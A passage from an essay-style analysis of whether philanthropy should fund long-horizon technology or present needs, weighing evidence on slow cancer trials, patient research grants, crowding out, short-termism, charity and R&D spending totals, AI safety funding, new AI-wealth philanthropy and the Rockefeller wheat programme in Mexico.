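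The study doesn't establish premise 3, that long-horizon technology is underfunded when all sources of money are counted. Around three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor had public funding, although public trials may be more likely to name their sponsor. The study also doesn't show that donors would do better by paying for the missing trials than by buying bed nets. The $89 billion figure covers only the benefit, because Budish and colleagues did not estimate how much the missing research would have cost.

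Heart disease suggests that donors could focus on research into surrogate endpoints, which trials can measure instead of waiting for outcomes such as heart attacks. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. After further trials, regulators accepted both as surrogate endpoints. Almost all of the main drugs for preventing heart disease, including statins, then reached the market because they lowered one or the other. Any single firm had little reason to pay for Framingham, because its competitors would also have benefited from the findings. A donor who helped to establish a reliable surrogate endpoint for another disease might lead firms to pay for many trials that are now too slow for them.

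### Longer grants for scientists

Donors can also give scientists more time in fields that governments already fund. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy, usually appoints biomedical researchers for five years and renews their appointments at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so researchers can change direction when an idea fails. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, typically gives grants of three to five years for specific projects and is less forgiving of failure.

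This can discourage risky work, as the geneticist Mario Capecchi found. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the projects in his grant application but advised him to drop a third, on altering chosen genes in mammals. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway. If it had failed, he would have lost his funding. It succeeded, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

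In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested whether patient funding produces more such work by studying 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. They first checked whether Hughes was as patient as it claimed. Hughes ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and 28 percent of the remaining ones after the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

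Azoulay and colleagues began with a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but depended on NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from their gender, experience, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier papers. They removed 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

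Hughes appointments increased the number of papers scientists published by 39 percent, the number in the most cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number in the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The gap opened only after four or five years, by which time many NIH grants would have come up for renewal. In a simpler comparison that did not use each scientist's earlier output as a baseline, Hughes scientists also had about 35 percent more flops, papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment.

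The main difficulty is that Hughes chose people it expected to do outstanding work. The matching accounts for their records but not their plans, and a panel of eminent scientists may be good at spotting who is about to try something bold. The extra flops make it less likely that Hughes merely picked the most talented people, since talent alone should lead to fewer flops, but they are equally consistent with Hughes having picked people who already liked taking risks.

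Hughes scientists also received generous budgets and detailed advice from leading researchers, so the effect may not come from the longer funding. Hughes scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the programme might be hard to expand, because good advice takes a lot of leading researchers' time.

This is fairly good evidence that a donor who has already chosen biomedical research should give scientists time and freedom. It is little help in deciding whether to choose a field that may need thirty years of work, because a Hughes scientist had to produce something impressive within about ten years.

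There is separate evidence that letting firms choose what to develop matters. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell's summary of her research for NBER, describes a study she worked on of two kinds of US Air Force competition for small firms. When firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force needed, winning made them more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt their work. When the Air Force specified in detail what it wanted, winning had no measurable effect.

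### Whether public money displaces private money

Grants may pay for work that firms would have funded anyway, which economists call crowding out. They may also lead firms to invest their own money. Most of the evidence concerns government grants, but donations to the same kind of research could have similar effects.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2018), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used the NIH's funding rules to measure how public funding for medical research affects private patenting. Reviewers score applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its budget runs out. Whether an application near the cutoff gets funded is largely luck, so some research areas receive more money than others by chance. Private firms went on to produce 2.7 more patents in areas that received an extra $10 million, or about one patent for every two or three grants.

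That is a net increase because the researchers counted private patents in each area even if they did not build directly on NIH-funded work. Any research that firms abandoned because of the public money would have reduced the total. But some patents are worth far more than others, and patent counts don't measure whether patients got better.

Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. This is further evidence that a disease's own budget is a poor guide to how neglected it is.

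Howell studied the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms, which typically go to one or two of about 11 applicants in each competition. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win, so a firm just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell found that an early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported an increase from 10 to 19 percent.

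These grants were worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea could succeed. They also led to more patents, but it is unclear how many more. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, estimates that patents, weighted by how often others cited them, rose by about 250 percent. A National Academies review of the 2017 paper gives an increase of at least 30 percent.

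Larger grants did much less. Firms that won an early grant could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, but it had no measurable effect except on patents. Almost 40 percent of early winners didn't apply, and many of them had already raised venture capital. The benefits were also smaller for firms that had already won awards, with each earlier award reducing the effect of a new one on patents by about 20 percent. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants seem to have replaced private investment.

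Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions. A 2000 study by Scott Wallsten, described in Howell's slides for the National Academies, compared 367 firms that won grants from the same federal programme with 90 that were rejected. Wallsten found that the grants crowded out private research spending and had no measurable effect on employment. Howell's method is more convincing because it compares firms that officials had judged nearly equal. But studies of government spending on energy research as a whole also disagree about whether it crowds out private spending.

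Researchers may also do different work when private money replaces public money. Howell and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. These researchers' chance of founding a high-technology company fell by nearly half, while their chance of being named an inventor on a patent doubled. They also published less, especially in basic science. This was partly because they turned to firms for money, and firms wanted to own the results. A donor who lets researchers publish freely could therefore be useful even where firms are willing to pay.

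These findings support small, early grants to new firms over large grants to established ones. They don't show whether a government would cut its own spending after a donor began funding, which matters more in fields where most funding is public.

### Pressure from the stock market

The cancer study doesn't show whether firms are too impatient, but newer research offers some evidence that the stock market makes them so. In *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026) studied companies that had an incentive to buy back their shares to meet an earnings target. A buyback can help a company that is about to miss analysts' forecast of its earnings per share, because it divides the same earnings among fewer shares. The data cover 25 years, according to SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term* (2026).

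Almeida and colleagues found that this incentive made firms and their individual plants less productive, partly because the firms invested less in technology that would have raised productivity. This is good evidence that quarterly targets can be harmful, but better equipment for an existing factory is not really long-horizon technology.

INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a more relevant study, published in *Management Science*, of thousands of American public companies between 1997 and 2015. Companies under more short-term financial pressure produced fewer patents that later inventors built on, and fewer that combined ideas in new ways. Start-ups and other private firms did not fully make up for the decline.

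To test whether the pressure was the cause, the researchers looked at changes in which institutions owned a company's shares, and compared companies before and after they merged or moved between public and private ownership. A merger changes much else about a company, so these comparisons isolate the effect of the pressure less well than Howell's. The study also measured how influential and novel the patents were, not how long the inventions took to reach the market.

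Some of the damage that short-term investors do to corporate research may be temporary. Chief Investment Officer's *How Short-Term Activists Hurt Long-Term Investors* reports a finding by Cremers, Pareek and Sautner that firms cut research when short-term investors bought their shares and resumed it when those investors left.

Sceptics think the problem is exaggerated. Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* argues that the evidence for it is lacking. The World Economic Forum (2015) published an article pointing out that mutual funds had held shares for an average of 12 to 15 months for decades, and that American research spending was not falling. Stannard-Stockton's figures show a large fall in holding periods, but they start in the 1950s, so most of the fall may have come before the period the article describes.

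Steady research spending is weak evidence that firms are patient, because a firm can spend the same amount while moving from slow projects to quick ones. Both the cancer study and the *Management Science* study are about this shift.

In *Corporate Myopia*, the CFA Institute takes a position between the two sides. It says that most American companies plan their investments over years, and that making them report less often than every quarter would change little. It thinks the timing of executives' pay puts much more pressure on them than quarterly reporting does. It also cites a 2016 study in which firms that published long-term forecasts invested no more for the long term than firms that published only short-term ones.

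The 2026 studies make it more likely that some listed companies are less patient than society, which would put η, the measure of a firm's patience in Budish and colleagues' model, below 1. Nobody has yet measured how far below, so it is unclear how much slow research the companies' impatience prevents.

### How far the results apply outside medicine

Drugs fit the theory behind premise 1 unusually well, because they need long trials after patenting and are easy to copy. Many also stay in use long after their patents expire. Budish and colleagues note that in other industries, inventions often become obsolete well before their patents expire. If a new kind of battery takes five years to develop and something better replaces it eight years later, a 20-year patent covers its whole useful life, so the patent's expiry would not deter a firm from developing it.

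Energy firms have other reasons to avoid slow projects. Cohen et al. (2026) review the federal small-business grants and list the main obstacles as a shortage of private buyers and investors, high technical uncertainty and long development times. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* adds that polluters do not have to pay for their carbon emissions. This makes clean technology less profitable no matter how quickly a firm can develop it, so a donor might do more by campaigning for a carbon price than by funding research.

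Howell's results suggest that money is also short at the start of an energy firm's life. Many more firms could attract private investors once a small grant had paid for a test of their idea. This fits the case for programmes like Thiel's Breakout Labs, but it doesn't show that investors would refuse to fund the later years of development.

Research on ageing is more like cancer prevention than the other causes at Thiel's 2010 event are. A drug that slowed ageing might need decades of trials in healthy people, unless researchers found a reliable early sign that it worked. The cancer results therefore give donors a reason to fund the search for such a sign as well as the trials.

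These tests provide much weaker evidence about nanotechnology or floating cities. Survival rates predict how long a cancer trial will take, but no comparable measure exists for those projects, and there is no group of similar but quicker projects to compare them with. If firms don't invest in them, the reason may be the long wait or the chance that they will never work.

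## What funding figures show about present needs and long-term work

The cancer trials show which projects firms avoid, but not whether charities and governments attend mainly to present needs (premise 2) or whether long-horizon technology is underfunded (premise 3). Testing those claims requires knowing who spends how much, and on what.

Americans gave about $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Religious organisations received the most, at $152 billion. Human services, such as food banks and homeless shelters, received $99.5 billion, education $92 billion and health $61 billion. International causes received $33 billion, about 5 percent of the total.

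Giving USA doesn't sort gifts by how soon they help. A gift to a hospital could pay for a nurse or for a twenty-year study, and $79 billion went to foundations, which may hold it for decades. Premise 2 is probably still right about charities, because congregations, shelters and schools mostly serve people who need something now. But most of those people live in the same rich country as the donors, so the total is weak evidence of how well donors have met the needs of the world's poorest people.

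### Present needs that still lack money

Donors can focus on a problem for decades and still leave some of the work unfunded. In CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* (July 2026), Glennerster and Rosenzweig listed some of the funding gaps. The US government paid out $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, down from an average of about $75 billion a year from 2022 to 2024. Meanwhile, 847 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day.

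One of the clearest gaps is in the treatment of severe wasting, the most dangerous form of malnutrition, which kills more than a million children a year. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, estimates that at least 20 million children suffer from it each year in the countries where it does nutrition work. After recent aid cuts, the IRC can treat only 600,000 of them. With more money, it thinks it could treat 10 million a year within five years and cut the cost from $67 to $44 per child.

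| Need | The gap | Estimated cost of closing some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating severe wasting | The IRC treats 600,000 of at least 20 million children | $450 million a year to treat 10 million |
| Malaria vaccination | More countries could add the vaccine to their routine programmes | $4–5 billion by 2030 |
| Finishing childhood vaccinations | 7.3 million children start but drop out before the measles vaccine | Up to $600 million a year for small payments to families in India, Indonesia and Tanzania |
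| Learning to read | 262–340 million children are in school but can't read adequately | $2.5–3.5 billion once, then $600 million a year |
| Leaving extreme poverty | 847 million people | $13 billion for the 52 million whom existing programmes could reach, or $212 billion for everyone |

The last row is for programmes that give a very poor family an asset such as livestock, along with food or cash, coaching and a way to save. The other rows add up to roughly $5 billion in the most expensive year, if donors spread the malaria money over four years and pay for all the reading lessons at once. That is less than 1 percent of what Americans give to charity.

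These are rough figures from people who want donors to fund the work. The IRC's costs are internal estimates, and Glennerster and Rosenzweig say they have worked closely with some of the organisations they recommend. The 600,000 figure also includes only the IRC's own patients, and other organisations treat some of the remaining children. Still, the gap would remain unless the estimates were wrong by a very large factor.

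A "well attended" need may still not be fully funded. For severe wasting, another $67 apparently pays for one more child's treatment. A donor can learn much more from that price than from the $617 billion total, but not how many of the treated children would otherwise have died.

Budget cuts can also make an old cause more neglected. If the United States were the only foreign aid donor and returns were logarithmic, cutting aid from $75 billion to $50 billion would raise the value of the next dollar by 50%.

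Poor countries' own governments also spend heavily on present needs. India spends about 5 percent of its GDP, or roughly $210 billion a year, on social protection. That is four times the US aid budget for 2025. This supports premise 2 and means a foreign donor should look for things these governments can't or won't pay for. Glennerster and Rosenzweig, for example, suggest adding small incentives to vaccine registries that governments already run.

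### Research money from governments and firms

Nobody publishes a total for spending on long-horizon technology, because research statistics don't record how long anyone expects to wait for a result. They do divide spending by type of work. The United States spent about $993 billion on research and development in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. Of that, $668 billion went to development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products, $180 billion to applied research, and $145 billion to basic research.

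Basic research is the closest category in these figures to long-term work, but the match is poor. Some basic research results find a use within months, while an 18-year trial of a cancer drug doesn't count as basic research. The $145 billion can therefore show only whether funders spend large sums on research with no immediate product.

The U.S. federal government funded 40 percent of American basic research in 2024 and businesses funded 34 percent, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The government's share was about $58 billion, slightly more than it spent on foreign aid the following year.

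Premise 2 is therefore only half right about the US government. The government does attend mainly to present needs, since it spends far more on pensions and medical care for its own citizens than on research. But a donor choosing between research and help for the poorest people abroad can't assume that the government has covered that help and ignored research. Nearly half of federal research money also goes to development rather than research itself, so the total may somewhat overstate the government's support for long-term work.

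The businesses' share comes to about $49 billion, more than seven times what outside nonprofits give to university research of every kind. This suggests that businesses don't care only about quick results, and it fits Rosenberg's point that firms pay for basic research to keep up with a field. Still, firms spend most of their research money on development, so AAU, an association of American research universities, is broadly right that universities do much of the fundamental research and firms turn it into products.

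Business spending on research and development also rose 6.9 percent in 2024, to $765 billion, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*. Like the earlier evidence of steady spending, this total doesn't show whether firms chose long-term or short-term projects.

American firms spent large sums on two of the causes at Thiel's 2010 event in 2023, with $65 billion going to AI research and development and $39 billion to nanotechnology, according to the National Science Board. The nanotechnology spending was probably mostly for work on products such as computer chips and materials, not the molecule-by-molecule manufacturing that the Foresight Institute hoped for. A donor could therefore call nanotechnology crowded or almost unfunded, depending on how they define it.

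### What philanthropy gives to science

Estimates of philanthropic support for science differ by a factor of more than seven, mostly because they include different kinds of giving. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used tax forms from 685,397 American nonprofits to find nearly a million grants made between 2010 and 2019. By the end of that period, universities and research institutions were receiving about $30 billion a year. But donors designated only 30 to 40 percent of their gifts to universities for research. The rest can pay for buildings, scholarships or administration. Grants explicitly for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

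More recent estimates have the same problem. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026*, philanthropy supported $27 billion, or 21 percent, of the basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, and the federal government supported half. Yet NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* shows nonprofits paying for only $6.7 billion of the universities' $117.7 billion in research that year, less than 6 percent.

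The universities themselves provided another $30.2 billion. Some of that presumably came from endowments that donors had built up over generations, and the larger estimate probably includes that endowment money.

| What the estimate counts | Yearly amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All grants to universities and research institutions, late 2010s | About $30 billion | Shekhtman and colleagues |
| Basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes, 2024 | $27 billion | Science Philanthropy Alliance |
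| University research paid for by outside nonprofits, 2024 | $6.7 billion | NCSES |
| Grants explicitly for research or health, late 2010s | Nearly $4 billion | Shekhtman and colleagues |

People can cite the bottom row as evidence that donors neglect science and the top row as evidence that they don't. Neither row separates funding for a technology that might take thirty years from funding for a study that will finish next spring. The $4 billion figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out gifts from individuals and from the fifth of foundations that filed their taxes on paper.

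By every estimate, philanthropy funds a small part of American research. Businesses fund 75 percent of the national total and the federal government about 19 percent. Philanthropy matters more at universities, but even there the federal government is by far the largest funder.

Findings by Shekhtman and colleagues give some reason to doubt that donors to science compared their options carefully. After excluding some special cases, the researchers found that 49 percent of the money stayed in the donor's state, ten times as much as random giving would produce. Even 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance science gave an average of 30 percent of their money within their own states.

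Donors also tend to keep funding the same institutions. A foundation that has supported an institution for seven years has a nearly 90 percent chance of doing so again the next year, and the amount usually hardly changes. Steady funding like this is useful for long projects. Shekhtman and colleagues say it can support work that isn't yet ready for a federal grant, but they also warn that it may reflect inertia.

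This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for overlooked research. If a laboratory lacks money because no foundation is nearby, its small budget is not evidence that its work is poor. But the study is about which institutions receive money, and a donor choosing between ageing research and fusion needs to know why whole fields lack it.

Premise 3 is hard to defend as a claim about research in general when a single country spends nearly $1 trillion a year on research. The premise could still be true of particular technologies, but a donor has to check each one.

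### How AI stopped being neglected

A check of how much funding a field receives can go out of date within a few years. AI was a fringe interest for donors when the Singularity Institute presented at Thiel's 2010 event, and Founders Fund still considered it poorly funded around 2011. By 2023, American firms alone were spending $65 billion a year on AI research and development, more than the federal government spends on basic research in all fields combined.

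The money has kept growing since then. In May, Ransohoff (2026) added up the likely donations from AI fortunes in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valuing OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic, another AI company, at $900 billion. An estimate she drew on had valued Anthropic at $350 billion. In November, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

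Nearly all the money for AI came from firms and investors. This is some evidence against the view that markets will never pay for a technology that takes decades, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because the largest sums arrived once AI companies had products to sell. Investors may have ignored AI until the wait for returns became short.

If a donor had decided in 2011 to fund general AI research for twenty years because nobody else would, the donor would have needed a new plan well before 2031. The early gifts might still have been valuable. But investors will notice a neglected technology when it starts to succeed, so the better a donor is at picking technologies, the sooner others may start funding them.

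### The part that investors left alone

A well-funded technology can include neglected areas of work. AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, mostly has no product to sell and has attracted far less money than AI itself. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026.

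| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
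| Total | About $570 million | About $1.9 billion |

The totals are best guesses. They count some money twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI. The missing figure for Astralis makes the increase look a little larger than it was. But donations have clearly grown very fast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million.

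80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where a higher score means less funding. AI research by American firms scores about 0.4, while AI safety, counting only donations, scores about 4.5 for 2025 and 3.5 for 2026. A donor who ruled out AI in 2025 because the field as a whole was well funded would have missed AI safety, which had roughly a hundredth of the funding.

That advantage has already shrunk. If returns to yearly donations are logarithmic, the increase from $570 million to $1.9 billion means the next dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier. The scores also leave out AI companies' own spending on safety, so the field is less neglected than donations alone suggest. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic says it will continue its own safety research inside the company.

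Most of the growth has come from people who already cared about the subject. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving alone accounted for more than 70 percent of the 2025 total. Most of its funding comes from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the field might have had far less money if they had taken up another cause.

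Some areas within AI safety are themselves neglected. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, it gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. A donor would have to read the rejected applications to find out what another $132,000 could do. This small total also covers only one fund, and other donors may pay for the same research under another name.

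### The new money from AI

AI has also become a source of donations. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, counted three groups of donors in her estimate, published on 19 May 2026. The first is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI. The others are Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and its employees, whose donations the company has matched on generous terms.

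Her total came to about $370 billion. If the donors spent a tenth of it each year, they would give $37 billion annually. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15 percent a year, they would give closer to $100 billion. These amounts would raise US charitable giving by 6 to 17 percent.

Later, on 18 October, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Olson reports that the shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion in value. A month after the announcement, Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion. The right-hand column below repeats Ransohoff's calculation with the new figures, assuming that the founders still own 13 percent of the company and that employees' donations have risen with its value.

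| Donor | Estimate in May 2026 | With Anthropic at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (26% of $850 billion) | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders (80% of their 13% share) | $90 billion | $156 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund (5% of shares) | Not yet announced | $75 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | About $550 billion |
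| Yearly giving at 10% | $37 billion | About $55 billion |

Changes in share prices could easily move these figures by $100 billion. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion, while Ransohoff values the same stake at $220 billion. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Asterisk's audience in July that Ransohoff's numbers were reasonable as rough orders of magnitude but depended on two potentially volatile companies.

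### How much will donors pay out?

The 10 percent payout rate is harder to believe than the asset values. American families with at least $500 million give away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year, according to Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits and donors. The rate is this low even though more than 140 American billionaires have promised to give away half of their wealth. SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* calls the gap between what very rich people say they want to give and what they do give a "mystery".

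Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) uses the 1.2 percent figure to argue that actual giving will end up near the bottom of the range. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who consistently spent a tenth of their fortunes each year.

Applying 1.2 percent to all $370 billion would give only about $4.4 billion a year. That is probably too low, because $220 billion of the money already belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually have to follow the rule that private foundations pay out 5 percent a year, which would be $11 billion. If the founders and employees gave 1.2 percent of the other $150 billion, the total would be about $13 billion a year. That is a third of Ransohoff's lower figure, but more than the roughly $9 billion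 a year that the Gates Foundation spends.

The OpenAI Foundation's payments have been small so far. Reich noted in July that it had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a percent of its stake. In June, the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its programme on the risks of more capable AI. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of these grants by 1 November. But a new foundation needs time to hire people, so its first year may be a poor guide to how much it will give later.

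Anthropic's 5 percent will be held by a company it wholly owns. Olson reports that this will let the fund give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use but hasn't said what it would fund, so it isn't yet clear whether any of the money will go to long-term technology.

### Can anyone spend it well?

Ransohoff thinks charities, which already spend $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. She is less sure that $50 billion worth of projects would appeal to these donors. That sum would fund 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, but most of those organisations don't exist.

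Grantmakers are also in short supply. Coefficient Giving has about 75 staff working on AI safety grants and expects to give $1 billion, or $13 million per person. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, which has three publicly named members, to give $250 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew to more than twice its expected size. The fund's chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions, though he didn't blame the extra money.

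Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns that AI safety may be heading for a "funding shock" and models how much of the new money would reach the field and how much the field could use well. The second amount matters more to a donor if researchers are scarcer than money.

Work on present needs may be able to absorb more money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. Glennerster and Rosenzweig think donors could spend $50 billion a year through large existing organisations. One option is to pay into World Bank trust funds, where donors can reserve their money for particular programmes. These funds paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, 42 percent more than the year before. Glennerster and Rosenzweig see a shortage of experts to pick the best programmes,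 but suggest that research groups such as the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab could help.

Geneva Global agrees that donors should expand proven programmes before starting new ones, and complains that charities already run too many pilots. But an advocate of long-term technology could accept this and still prefer research. Being able to spend $50 billion on cash transfers shows only that the money would reach people. Showing that it would do more good than funding a laboratory requires a direct comparison. Glennerster and Rosenzweig themselves count research with large public benefits among the best opportunities for new donors.

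Some of the new money will go to that kind of research. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include life sciences and curing diseases, and the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, who held a similar job at Coefficient Giving, to run that work, according to the Associated Press (2026). If the foundation spent a third of an $11 billion yearly payout on medical research, that would nearly equal the combined value of all the grants explicitly for research or health that Shekhtman and colleagues found. Other donors might then do more good in fields that AI donors ignore, whether those fields involve slow research or care for sick children.

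Present needs and research overlap. Berger gives the example of a malaria vaccine, which would benefit people who are ill now but has to be developed first. Those people don't have the money to attract drug companies, and they can't vote in the elections that decide American research budgets. Research like this can be neglected because its beneficiaries are poor, regardless of how long it takes.

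Relying on AI fortunes also carries a particular risk for AI safety. The technology news site TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A fall in share prices could cut the field's budget just when its staff had doubled. Donors may also hesitate to fund criticism of the companies that made them rich. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees for this or a similar reason.

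Alongside its grants, Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. To protect its independence, it said in October 2026 that it would by default give all its shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. It expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

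## Case histories of donor-funded technology

Advocates of long-horizon giving often cite two historical examples as evidence that particular gifts made a difference, which spending totals can't show. One is the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research in Mexico, which led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and other crops through poor countries from the mid-1960s. The other is the contraceptive pill, whose development one rich widow largely funded.

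### Wheat in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation began its farm work in Mexico almost by accident. John Ferrell, one of its public health officers, pushed for such work in 1933, 1935 and 1936 without success, according to the foundation's *Food & Prosperity*. By late 1940 war had shut down most of the foundation's research funding in Europe and China, and its president looked for other places to spend the money. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division, later recalled telling him that he "did not have the faintest idea" whether the foundation could do anything useful in Mexico.

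The first sums were small. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Averting Millions of Deaths by Starvation* lists $20,000 for a survey of Mexican farming in 1943 and $192,800 for a laboratory the next year. The Mexican government provided land, labour, staff and money for buildings. Soto Laveaga points out in *CIMMYT's Early Years* that Mexico already had experiment stations, and that one aim of the partnership was to give them steadier funding. Norman Borlaug, the programme's wheat breeder, told a US Senate committee in 1979 that it began at least seven years before any other foreign technical aid in agriculture.

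Borlaug first targeted stem rust, a fungus that could ruin whole fields. Mexican wheat ripened early but caught the disease, while American wheat resisted it but ripened late, so he crossed the two. He grew one generation near sea level over the winter and the next in the highlands over the summer, which halved the time he needed to breed a new variety. Later he added dwarf wheat, whose short, stiff stems could hold up a heavy head of grain. Taller plants fell over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser.

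Mexico grew enough corn for itself by 1948, five years after the programme began, and enough wheat by 1956, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation’s Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*. India and Pakistan released the dwarf wheats in 1965, 22 years after the programme began. The largest benefits therefore came much later than the first results, and in countries outside the original plan.

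The benefits were also uneven. A government commission took over distribution of the new wheat seed in 1947, and within about ten years farmers were growing it on 90 percent of Mexico's wheat land. Wheat farmers tended to have large commercial farms, and they could save part of each harvest to sow the next year. Corn growers were mostly poor and farmed small plots, and many couldn't afford hybrid seed, irrigation and fertiliser. In 1963 hybrids covered less than 12 percent of the corn land.

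### What the Green Revolution was worth

Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated the effect of improved crop varieties on the developing world as a whole. International research centres released these varieties at different times for different crops, starting with rice and wheat in 1965 and reaching sorghum, millet and barley only in the 1980s. This let the researchers compare, across 90 developing countries, the yields of crops that had improved varieties with those of crops that didn't yet. They then used the mix of crops each country grew before the new varieties arrived to work out how much it stood to gain, and checked this against its actual economic growth.

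The Green Revolution's improved crop varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and their total loss of income by then would have been about $83 trillion. Their population would also have been 223 million larger, because the Green Revolution lowered birth rates.

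The income figures are less certain than the yield figures, because countries that grew a lot of rice and wheat may have become rich after 1965 for other reasons. Gollin and colleagues reply that the research centres chose crops because of fears of famine and revolution, not because they expected particular economies to do well. This addresses the most obvious form of the problem, but perhaps not every form.

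A ten-year delay is a more useful comparison for donors than a world with no Green Revolution. Gollin and colleagues found that without it, incomes might be half what they are, but they call that scenario somewhat implausible. Somebody would probably have bred these crops eventually. Scientists in rich countries had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, and the Green Revolution's breeders started from those scientists' best plants. The US government also had reasons to pay for the work, since it feared rural revolutions in Asia and Latin America.

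Without donors, the crops might not have arrived on time. Around 1960, India's national rice programme was making a few dozen crosses a year. The International Rice Research Institute, which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up in the Philippines in 1960, averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. Firms had little reason to fill the gap, because farmers could pass the seed on to their neighbours for free.

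A speed-up of several years therefore seems plausible, though Borlaug's claim of seven years is about foreign aid, and he was describing his own programme. Even a much shorter speed-up would have been very valuable. If the $83 trillion loss were spread evenly over the ten years, each day of delay would have cost about $23 billion. The Rockefeller Foundation would share the credit with Mexico, the Ford Foundation and the government aid agencies that joined later, but its part of the benefit could still be very large.

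### The pill

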